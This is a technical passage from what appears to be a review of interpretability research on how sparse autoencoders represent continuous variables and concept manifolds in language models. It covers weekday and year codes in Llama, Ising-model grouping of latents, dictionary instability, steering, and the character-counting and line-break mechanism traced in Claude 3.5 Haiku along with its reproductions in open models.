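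The scoring may be partly responsible, because the restricted R² can make a compact code look diluted. Once the greedy procedure has picked the latent for the positive half of an axis, it skips the latent for the negative half, which explains no further variance. A perfect cosine and sine code for a circle would score only 0.5 with two latents, and adding either of the other two next would not raise the score. Michaud and colleagues seem to have found codes of this kind, with two latents per dimension, when they varied the strength of their artificial features.

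The benchmark is also less crowded than a real network. The ambient dimensions of its 48 shapes add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so by the study's definition the shapes are not in superposition, although their random subspaces overlap somewhat.

### Years, weekdays and colours in Llama

For a real network, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, using the 4,096-number activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five types of SAE, which were ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which arranges its dictionary in nested groups. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and every type except the L1 one had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The main analysis used only the 16 SAEs, of the 25 they list, that explained more than 85% of the variance.

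They produced the manifolds with templates, such as "The date is" followed by one of 199 years, and took the activation at the last token. Other templates covered times of the week, about 900 colour codes, temperatures and ages. In the leading principal components, the days formed a circle, the years a helix, and the colours a bowl with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. When they moved an activation step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly, for example from "freezing" towards "burning". Clean shapes are easier to find with templates that vary little except in one value, and ordinary text may be messier.

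The restricted R², averaged over variables and SAE types, rose with the number of latents and levelled off only when that number was well above the ambient dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. The curve alone is weak evidence for this conclusion because of how the greedy procedure treats opposite directions, and the behaviour of single latents is better evidence.

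Most of the SAEs had latents that respond to the last digit of a year, so that one latent is active at 1967, 1977 and 1987. Other latents responded to the decade. Dividing the years this way takes about 30 latents, ten for the digits and twenty for the decades, instead of one for each of the 199 years. The repetition every ten years also resembles the circle with period 10 in the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. Tokenization may be a simpler explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so the last token of "1987" is "7", and a last-digit latent may be responding mainly to that token. Either way, each last-digit latent covers many separate stretches of the curve of years, so it is not a tile in the plain sense.

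For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three leading principal components, passed them through each SAE and coloured every point by its strongest latent. Each weekday had its own region. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and L1 SAEs by flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' account of receptive fields predicts. But colouring by the strongest latent always cuts a space into regions. Even the four-latent cosine and sine code would produce four sectors, so the map can't distinguish tiling from broad, overlapping latents.

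Latents for colour were less selective, and Bhalla and colleagues describe their tuning across hue as mixed. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, gives a clearer example with temperature. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the temperature range, and another, for extreme heat, at the other.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

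If a variable is spread over many latents, someone has to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped them by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this can fail in both regimes, because latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. They grouped latents by activity instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists devised for magnets:

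p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Given the states of all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be in the same state, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. An ordinary correlation doesn't separate this direct dependence from the case where two latents are correlated only because both go with a third. Neuroscientists use the same model for nerve cells, and *Ising models for networks of real neurons* reports that it describes the joint activity of 40 neurons very well.

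Each regime has its own pattern of signs.

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace capture | About the ambient dimension | Mostly positive, as the latents are active together |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative, as each latent excludes the others |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed |

To find groups of latents, they ran a community detection algorithm on the absolute values of the couplings, so that strong exclusion links two latents as firmly as strong cooperation. They then checked that each group's activity had only a few main dimensions.

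Exclusion is much harder to detect than cooperation when a variable is rare. Suppose that weekdays appear in 1% of tokens and seven latents divide them evenly. In a million tokens, a given pair of these latents would be active together about twice by chance, so a count of zero is weak evidence of exclusion. If two latents instead spanned the weekday plane and were both active on every weekday, they would be active together 10,000 times, compared with 100 expected by chance. Each shape in the benchmark was present in 8% of inputs, which made exclusion far easier to detect there than it would be in ordinary text.

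Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four other measures on Llama. They used labelled data to choose the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature, then checked whether each measure separated the nine latents into their three groups. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given another did best. The similarity between the latents' directions and the correlation between how strongly they activate both failed to separate the groups.

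The test is small, with only nine pairs of latents that belong together, and it gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler conditional probability. The choice of latents may also have biased the test against similarity of directions. If the top three came from the same greedy procedure as the restricted R², they would point in different directions by construction.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when run without labels on a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group that nobody had specified, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present the method as a source of hypotheses and call grouping after training a workaround. Goodfire says it is developing architectures designed to find manifolds.

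### Unstable dictionaries

Evidence that dictionaries are unstable predates this work. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Overlap fell as the dictionary or the number of active latents grew, and rose with longer training.

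Paulo and Belrose suggested that different seeds might find different ways of making a nonlinear feature linear, and Bhalla and colleagues make the same argument for manifolds. On an evenly filled circle of hues, a set of 24 latents works equally well after any rotation, so two runs may learn differently rotated sets. The argument is weaker for weekdays, because they form seven separate clusters with fixed positions that the latents can align with.

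For support, Bhalla and colleagues compared their different types of SAE. The SAEs' directions and their activity on random text matched poorly, but their activity on points from a single manifold matched well. This doesn't show that manifolds cause the instability. As they note, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so SAEs with low error would agree on a manifold's shape whatever made their latents differ.

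The closest independent test supports the mechanism more than it supports the examples. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents together occupied much the same subspace in each run. In an artificial data set with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to one plane, the ordinary features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

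A tiled plane should produce that pattern, but the subspace in GPT-2 was much larger than a handful of circles and curves would fill. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents filled about 60% of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Most of them also responded rarely, and to surface details of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their rarity.

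Their comparison of SAE types is better evidence about where splitting comes from. SAEs trained on the same layer with an L1 penalty, with about 62 active latents, had only 0.3% unstable latents, although they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. Since the network's activations were the same in both cases, manifolds in them may make instability possible, but the training method determines how much of it appears. Work on training supports this. *Position* (2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs with suitable choices, and *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to train independently.

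Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a rival account that does not require manifolds. They assume that a fixed set of features exists and prove that, with suitable sparsity, larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. On this account, SAEs differ mainly because they recover different numbers of features or because their training data make different features common. Peng et al. trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. Some broad features that had split in mid-sized dictionaries returned in the largest.

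Their theory doesn't apply to a tiled circle, however, because it requires that no small set of dictionary directions be linearly dependent, or nearly so. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, as are any two opposite directions. The 70% figure therefore suggests that most common latents behave like separate features, but it doesn't show what happens to those on a manifold. None of these studies compares how often latents on known manifolds reappear with how often equally common latents elsewhere do, which would settle the question.

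### Steering with one latent

*Steering* means changing an activation during a run to push the model's output towards a concept. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steer better than SAEs. According to Bhalla and colleagues, a latent that covers one patch of a curved manifold can only push an activation in a straight line, which takes it off the curve. On the flat weekday circle, adding the Thursday direction to a Tuesday activation at strength 1 turns it only as far as Wednesday. At strength 5 the sum points almost at Thursday, but it is nearly five times the normal length.

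A steering experiment directly supports this geometry. On prompts such as "What is four days after Monday?", *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths between two days with paths along a fitted curve. The curved paths moved the model's answers through the days in sequence, while the straight paths took them far from that sequence. The paper shares some authors with the SAE study. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that steering in a straight line breaks down on artificial manifolds once they are curved enough. Neither result involves an SAE latent.

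Studies of the poor steering scores mostly find other causes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored each latent's effect on the model's next word and showed that many latents detect something in the input but have little effect on the output. On AxBench, at layer 31 of a Gemma 2 model, previously published SAE steering had scored 0.140 out of 2. The paper's own steering setup scored 0.387 before any filtering and 0.470 after keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, scored 0.580, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.072. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA by using tagged forum posts to choose and label latents, and by tuning the strength for each latent separately.

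These gains all come from single latents, without accounting for curves, so most of the early failure can't have been due to manifolds. The example concepts, such as hair or baseball, are also topics, for which a fixed direction may be adequate. Steering can be brittle for topics too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a latent for coffee and health steered well at a factor of 5, behaved unexpectedly at 6 and broke the output at 8.

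*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary need a smaller push than isolated ones to change the model's behaviour, because the push also activates the neighbours. Latents that finely tile a curve have close neighbours, so a small push on one of them may be enough to change behaviour, contrary to what the manifold account might suggest. But the paper measured how large a push makes a model start refusing requests, not whether a push towards Thursday also moves the model towards nearby days.

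### Labels for single latents

In automatic labelling, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it, and the description is scored by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other texts. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a latent covering one patch of a manifold has no full meaning alone, so its label will be empty or false. Their own examples suggest a milder problem, that a label can be accurate but omit the larger family the latent belongs to. "Cold weather and its effects" fairly describes a latent at the cold end of the temperature range, and "years ending in 7" would exactly describe a last-digit latent.

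Independent studies find a different problem, that good scores are too easy to get. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, and descriptions of the latents could still score highly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites similar work in which random features matched trained SAEs on automatic labelling. Manifolds can't explain this, because it happens where there is no learned structure to tile. Scores for real latents also vary in ways that have little to do with continuous variables. Stable latents in GPT-2 had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that many latents appearing in only one run are still easy to describe.

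## Counting characters in a line: one computation described two ways

Researchers can use a family of latents that each cover part of a variable's range to find where a network stores the variable and what it computes from it, even though each latent can look vague on its own. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced one such computation from start to finish in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The variable is the number of characters since the last line break. They described the computation once in terms of latents and once in terms of a curve, and consider both descriptions correct.

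### Where to break a line

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model trained on them has to predict where lines end. Haiku receives a sequence of tokens without character counts. To predict a line break, it has to compute how many characters are in the current line and how wide the document's lines are, then compare the space left with the length of the next word.

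In the main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left, so the right next token is a line break. A shorter word, such as "tin", would have fit. For broader tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

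Haiku builds up the count with attention heads, which at each token take a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Five heads in the first layer do most of the early counting. Each puts its weight on the last line break for the first s tokens of a line, then spreads it over up to r recent tokens. Because the average token has about four characters, a head's output favours a count of about 4s while its weight is on the line break, and about 4(s + r) once none of the weight is there. For one head that Gurnee and colleagues describe in detail, s is about 4 and r is at most about 8, so the two counts are about 16 and at most about 48. The head raises its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

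Such a head does little more on its own than separate the early part of a line from the late part. But the heads switch over at different points, so their sum distinguishes positions much more finely. The summed output of the five heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Heads in the second layer also use the first layer's estimate, which makes the result more precise.

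### Ten latents for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues first studied the count with a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a variant of the SAE whose latents each span several layers. They averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten whose average rose and fell smoothly as the line got longer. On the last token before "aluminum", two of the ten were active, one that responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another that responds to roughly 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten are active together.

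They compare these latents to place cells, with the count corresponding to the animal's location. The ranges also widen as the count grows, so the latents for long lines are less specific than those for short ones. Animals also perceive larger numbers less precisely. The task doesn't require this loss of precision, since a word that is one character too long has to go on the next line whether the line holds 30 characters or 140.

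By the definitions in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, this family tiles the variable, with overlap between neighbours, as other dictionaries tile weekdays, though the tiling is small. Michaud and colleagues had worried that larger dictionaries would use more and more latents for a single manifold. Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, and they conclude that this problem doesn't arise here. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is at its minimum, fixes the position of the first ranges, which then constrain the rest.

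They did find some splitting. Three latents covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was nearly full. Their method of selecting latents may hide more splitting. A latent that is active only in lines of one width has a low average at every count, so a search for large differences between averages would tend to miss it. The result is good evidence that latents don't divide the count into ever finer slices, but weaker evidence that there aren't many latents for combinations of count and width.

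### The same count as a curve

For the second description, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 at each count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components of these 150 averages contain 95% of their variance. In the first three, the counts lie in order along a helix-like curve, similar to the one Kantamneni and Tegmark found for whole numbers. The other three components add a more complicated twist.

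A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but, as with years, the counts need not lie along a straight line. The curve also has limited precision. Probes trained to pick the exact count out of 150 possibilities had a typical error of about five characters.

The first-layer heads account for much of the bending. As the count grows, each head's output moves along a nearly straight ray. The heads switch over at different counts, so their sum moves mostly in one direction at first and then in others, which bends its path. A single head could not produce this path, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and can't have more curvature than they do.

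When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks at the latents' own directions. They compare this to approximating a smooth curve with a spline, a chain of simple pieces joined at fixed points. The relative strengths of two neighbouring latents give the position between them, so ten latents are enough for 150 counts, and listing only which latents are active loses much of the information.

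### Rotating one curve onto another

Haiku also stores the document's line width on the line-break tokens. Line width has its own family of latents and its own curve. The model has to compare the two curves to determine whether the line is nearly full.

An attention head does this by multiplying the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another. The inner product of the results is a score that determines how much weight the earlier token gets. If the model stored the count i and the width w as lengths along one direction, the score would be proportional to i × w. A line with 42 characters would then score higher against a width of 60 than a width of 50, although a width of 60 leaves more room. The score would rise steadily with the width and have no peak near the end of the line.

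A circle allows a better comparison. Suppose that each character corresponds to 2 degrees, and that the head's matrices rotate the count forward by 16 degrees, or eight characters. The score is then

cos(2(w − i) − 16), with the angle in degrees

and it peaks at exactly eight remaining characters, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this to the actual curves, which they call *boundary heads*. A boundary head turns the count's curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is almost full. The same head works for every width.

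One boundary head isn't enough, because its output can be similar at two different distances from the end of the line, such as 5 and 17 characters. Haiku therefore uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different rotation. Each head's output varies almost along a single line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that spaces the distances evenly. These two dimensions contain 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. The latents that respond to this distance resemble boundary cells, which are active when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

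The last step is simpler. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If the number of remaining characters i is represented along a direction u and the word length j along a perpendicular direction v, the activation contains iu + jv. Reading it along v − u gives j − i, which is positive exactly when the word doesn't fit. If both quantities used the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum, so two characters left before an eight-letter word would look the same as eight left before a two-letter word.

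On real text, a flat boundary fitted to the averages separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, so a randomly chosen break scored higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some of the error arises because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the character count's subspace from the activations at one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. Removing the subspace for characters remaining had the same selective effect.

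In a finer test, they changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example. At the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. They set the count six characters lower at the earlier token to keep the two consistent. Changing activations only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. This test uses a single prompt, but together with the removal experiment it is strong evidence that the small subspace represents the count.

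They also used their account of the mechanism to design a misleading input. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted this string into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well, and Haiku no longer predicted a line break. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Without an insertion, Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79, and it remained the top prediction with most insertions. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols, and the disruption correlated with how much the insertion drew attention away from the previous line break.

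### Why the curve bends

Gurnee and colleagues say the model represents a single number as a curve through six dimensions because this is a compromise between distinguishing nearby counts and using few dimensions. A one-hot code would need 150 perpendicular directions, far too much of the activation space. Along a single line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so large counts would need very long vectors. Networks also rescale activations at each layer, which leaves mainly their direction. After rescaling, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, so 150 counts would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

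Extra dimensions let the curve turn more often, as Olah had suspected networks might do. Take the circle with 2 degrees per character and add two more circles, on which the count goes round two and three times as fast. If all three have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two counts an angle d apart is

(cos d + cos 2d + cos 3d)/3

For counts ten characters apart, the similarity is 0.74, compared with 0.94 on the single circle. As a side effect of this gain, the similarity falls below zero, reaching −0.44 for counts 37 characters apart, and then climbs back to just above zero at 64. Gurnee and colleagues call these repeated rises and falls *ringing*, and they found them in the average activations, the probes and the latents' directions. They call a curve with this property *rippled*. In the first layers of Haiku, the representation of the count becomes more sharply peaked from one layer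 to the next and the ringing becomes stronger, as we would expect from the compromise.

The toy model starts from an ideal case of 150 unit vectors on a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Keeping only the top five eigenvectors of the similarity matrix gives the best five-dimensional approximation, which is a rippled curve with ringing. The same mathematics gives waves for the months, with associations between words in place of similarities. So we can't tell from ripples alone whether they come from word statistics or from a need to tell values apart. The character count is a better case for the second explanation than the months are, because Haiku has to compute the count and small errors hurt its performance on the task.

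A simulation produces the same shape without using eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. With more dimensions or fewer attracting neighbours, the curve bent more. In three dimensions it resembled the seam of a baseball, like the curves that Modell and colleagues had plotted for hues, dates and years. The simulation shows that rippling is the best solution to the problem as they pose it, in which each value should resemble a fixed number of neighbours, but it doesn't show that Haiku is trained to solve this problem.

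The boundary heads also need a single linear map that slides the curve along itself, which the simulated curves lack. Such a map exists for a curve made of circles, because it can turn each circle through its own angle, but usually not for a curve that merely has many bends. Haiku's curve is close to one made of circles. Waves of different frequencies explain at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The widening of the ranges may account for much of the gap, since exact waves treat all counts alike.

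### An earlier toy model

Anthropic's researchers considered continuous variables before they had good dictionaries. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah and Josh Batson asked why a vision model has about ten curve detectors when one neuron could represent the angle, or two could represent its sine and cosine.

They adapted the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Instead of independent features, they placed many features at equal spacing around a circle. Each data point had a random angle θ and a random strength m, and the feature at angle φ had the value

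m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ determines how finely the network has to distinguish angles. With ℓ = 1, each data point activates features over half of the circle, and with ℓ = 1/3, over a sixth of it. When Olah and Batson varied ℓ, they observed what they call *emergent discretization*, in which the trained network divided the continuous circle into separate pieces. They speculated that this might be what people mean by features.

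This experiment uses no sparse dictionary, so if the result held, at least some of the splitting would come from networks themselves. But Olah and Batson describe it as extremely preliminary, and they suspect that the discretization at the smallest length scale may be a failure of training. In the later work on Haiku, which they also co-authored, the average activations instead follow a curve, and the kinks at the ten latents' directions appear in the reconstruction. This suggests that the ten pieces come from the dictionary.

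### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the strengths of the ten latents and the position on the curve determine each other. One can also describe the computation in two ways, either by listing how strongly each latent for the count interacts with each latent for the width through a boundary head, or by saying that the head rotates one curve relative to the other.

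The latent description is longer than the geometric one. If the width also had ten latents, a full latent description would need 100 interactions for one boundary head and 300 for three. The geometric description needs one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a *complexity tax*. A description in terms of latents may be true but much more complicated than the computation it describes.

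However, they needed the latents to find the curve. At first they used only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't expect the width to be stored only on line breaks. From the latents, they learned which variables to look for and where. But the latents were hard to interpret too. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted their activity on text of known width.

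This approach also depends on knowing the variable. It is easy to count characters, label every token and plot the average activations, but much harder to do the same for a concept without an obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues say that the geometric approach may not extend far beyond quantities like this, and they call for methods that find such shapes automatically.

### Reproductions in open models

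Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place and how well a linear probe could read the character count from its activations.

| Model | Breaks predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
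|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (accuracy across all sizes) | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have the main ingredients found in Haiku. Their average activations lie along a smooth curve, ordered by count. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, many latents are most active at one count. The peaks of the 20 latents that vary most with position cover almost the whole line, and the curve rebuilt from such latents nearly coincides with the original. Automatic labels often missed the latents' role in counting, as one would expect from Gurnee and colleagues.

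Probes can read the character count slightly more easily from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks correctly. As with GPT-2's circle of weekdays, being able to read the count from a model doesn't show that the model uses it well, and the probes in this study don't test whether the model uses it.

Sinii and Balagansky's results differ from the original study's in two ways. Among the seven models they probed, the best layer was never one of the first two, and it was usually between layers 3 and 6. Three components also explained about 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku needed six to reach 95%. If extra dimensions provide resolution, a model with a less precise count would need fewer of them, but nobody has tested this explanation. In the online edition of the study, T-Tech, the researchers' organisation,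 also reports that the rotation in the stronger models has a period of about 155 characters. This is nearly the length of the test lines, so it may reflect the range of counts the researchers sampled.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence for an open model in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Removing these three dimensions greatly increased the model's errors at every line width they tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

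Todd and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to bring its curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average distance between its line breaks and the correct position fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task reduced it to 4.6. But when they copied only the cleaner helix into the original model, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Training towards the helix therefore improves the model partly through changes outside the helix. The subspace matters for line breaking, but a cleaner helix there does little by itself to improve the model's counting.

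The mechanism may also serve other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compares its current position with a target length when it writes a sentence of a fixed number of words. They found the same geometric pattern as in Haiku, and the same mechanism in several other tasks, including some where the model has to infer the target length from context. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication.

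Results are more mixed for other ordered variables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component contained more than 90% of the variance between the average activations, and they consider this a replication of the curve in Haiku. But a single component can only describe a straight line. For brackets, the high percentage may mostly reflect one outlier, because depth 0 has its own direction while depths 2 to 10 nearly coincide. They found no ordered curve for the size of numbers, and none of the 20 latents that varied most rose or fell steadily with size.

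Bassi and Tomar also measured how much attention heads rearrange the distances between values, on a scale where 0 means no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. The Qwen heads still kept the indentation levels in order. Replacing the subspaces they found made the variables much harder to read with a probe, but Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether it changes what the models write.

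## Quantities that always have a value

The character count in a line of text, a word's position in its sentence, and a patch's location and brightness in a photograph always have a value. Sparse models assume that each feature is absent from most inputs, which is false for these variables even if the network stores each one in the simplest way, as a length along one fixed direction.

### The cost of a latent that is always active

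Suppose a variable v, such as position in a text, is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1 after the SAE's offset accounts for its average. The network stores it as v times a unit vector d. If the dictionary leaves v out, the squared error averages 1/3, the mean of v². Two codes can represent v exactly. One moves the offset to the low end of the range and uses a single latent with strength v + 1. The other uses two latents, one along d for positive values and one along −d for negative values.

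| Code | Squared error | Active latents per input | Mean L1 sum | Inputs on which each latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | None |
| One latent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Opposed pair | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The L1 penalty favours the pair, while a penalty on the number of active latents treats the two codes alike. Because of L1 shrinkage, a variable that never contributes more than λ/2 gets no latent. Latents can tile a variable that follows a curve, but not one that follows a straight line through the offset, because every point on that line lies in direction d or −d. For example, 24 latents could tile the hue of an image patch, each active on about 4% of patches, and one could not tell from their frequencies that hue is always present.

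How often v is present doesn't affect this choice. If v were present in only 1% of inputs, the error without a latent and the penalty with one would both be a hundred times smaller. A sparsity penalty therefore doesn't prevent latents that are active on every input.

The more serious problem is that the SAE can no longer tell which directions the network uses. Suppose two independent variables like v lie along perpendicular directions, with an opposed pair for each. The mean L1 sum is 1. If all four latents turn by 45 degrees, so that each mixes the two variables, the reconstruction is still exact and the sum falls to 0.94. For two rare variables that never occur together, the same turn raises the sum from 0.5 to 0.71 on inputs where one is present. The penalty finds the right directions for the rare variables and prefers the wrong ones for the variables that are always present. (If the values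 followed a normal distribution, it would have no preference.)

### Dense latents in Gemma

Researchers call latents *dense* if they are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 10% and studies the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Its figures imply about 105 dense latents at layer 25, near the end of the network. These are under 1% of the dictionary, but on average more than ten of them must be active on each token.

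Most latents that are active on over 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to their own. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together. These are the opposed pairs from the calculation, in which two latents cover one line.

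To find latents for position, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. For each latent, they projected the activations onto its direction and computed the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a latent as a position latent if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the network, while those for sentences and paragraphs are mostly before layer 10. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks inserted only as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs.

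Sun and colleagues chart the position latents layer by layer without giving a total. All their classes together explain less than half of the dense latents, so position accounts for an even smaller share. But their count is a poor guide to how much of the dictionary represents position, because a rank correlation detects a projection that rises or falls steadily and would miss a latent that peaks in the middle of a paragraph. Several of the ten latents that together cover the range of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are of that kind.

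The other classes also mostly track properties that every token has.

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | Which of the text's current topics is under discussion |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

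The alphabet latents represent a variable with few values, using roughly one latent per value. At layer 25, the latents for R, T and M are each active on about 15% of tokens. Narrower latents cover combinations such as B followed by R and are active on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute these narrower latents to feature splitting.

Some nullspace latents affect how uncertain the model is about the next token, another quantity that always has a value. Removing one pair's direction changed this uncertainty much more than removing random latents did. Freezing the step that rescales activations reduced the effect, which suggests the model adjusts its confidence through that step. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

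The meaning of context-binding latents changes from text to text. For example, one pair separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs, another language model judged which side each continuation resembled. It found 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the best pairs when given examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. A label based on many texts would therefore not describe what these latents do in any one of them.

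### Are dense latents artefacts of training?

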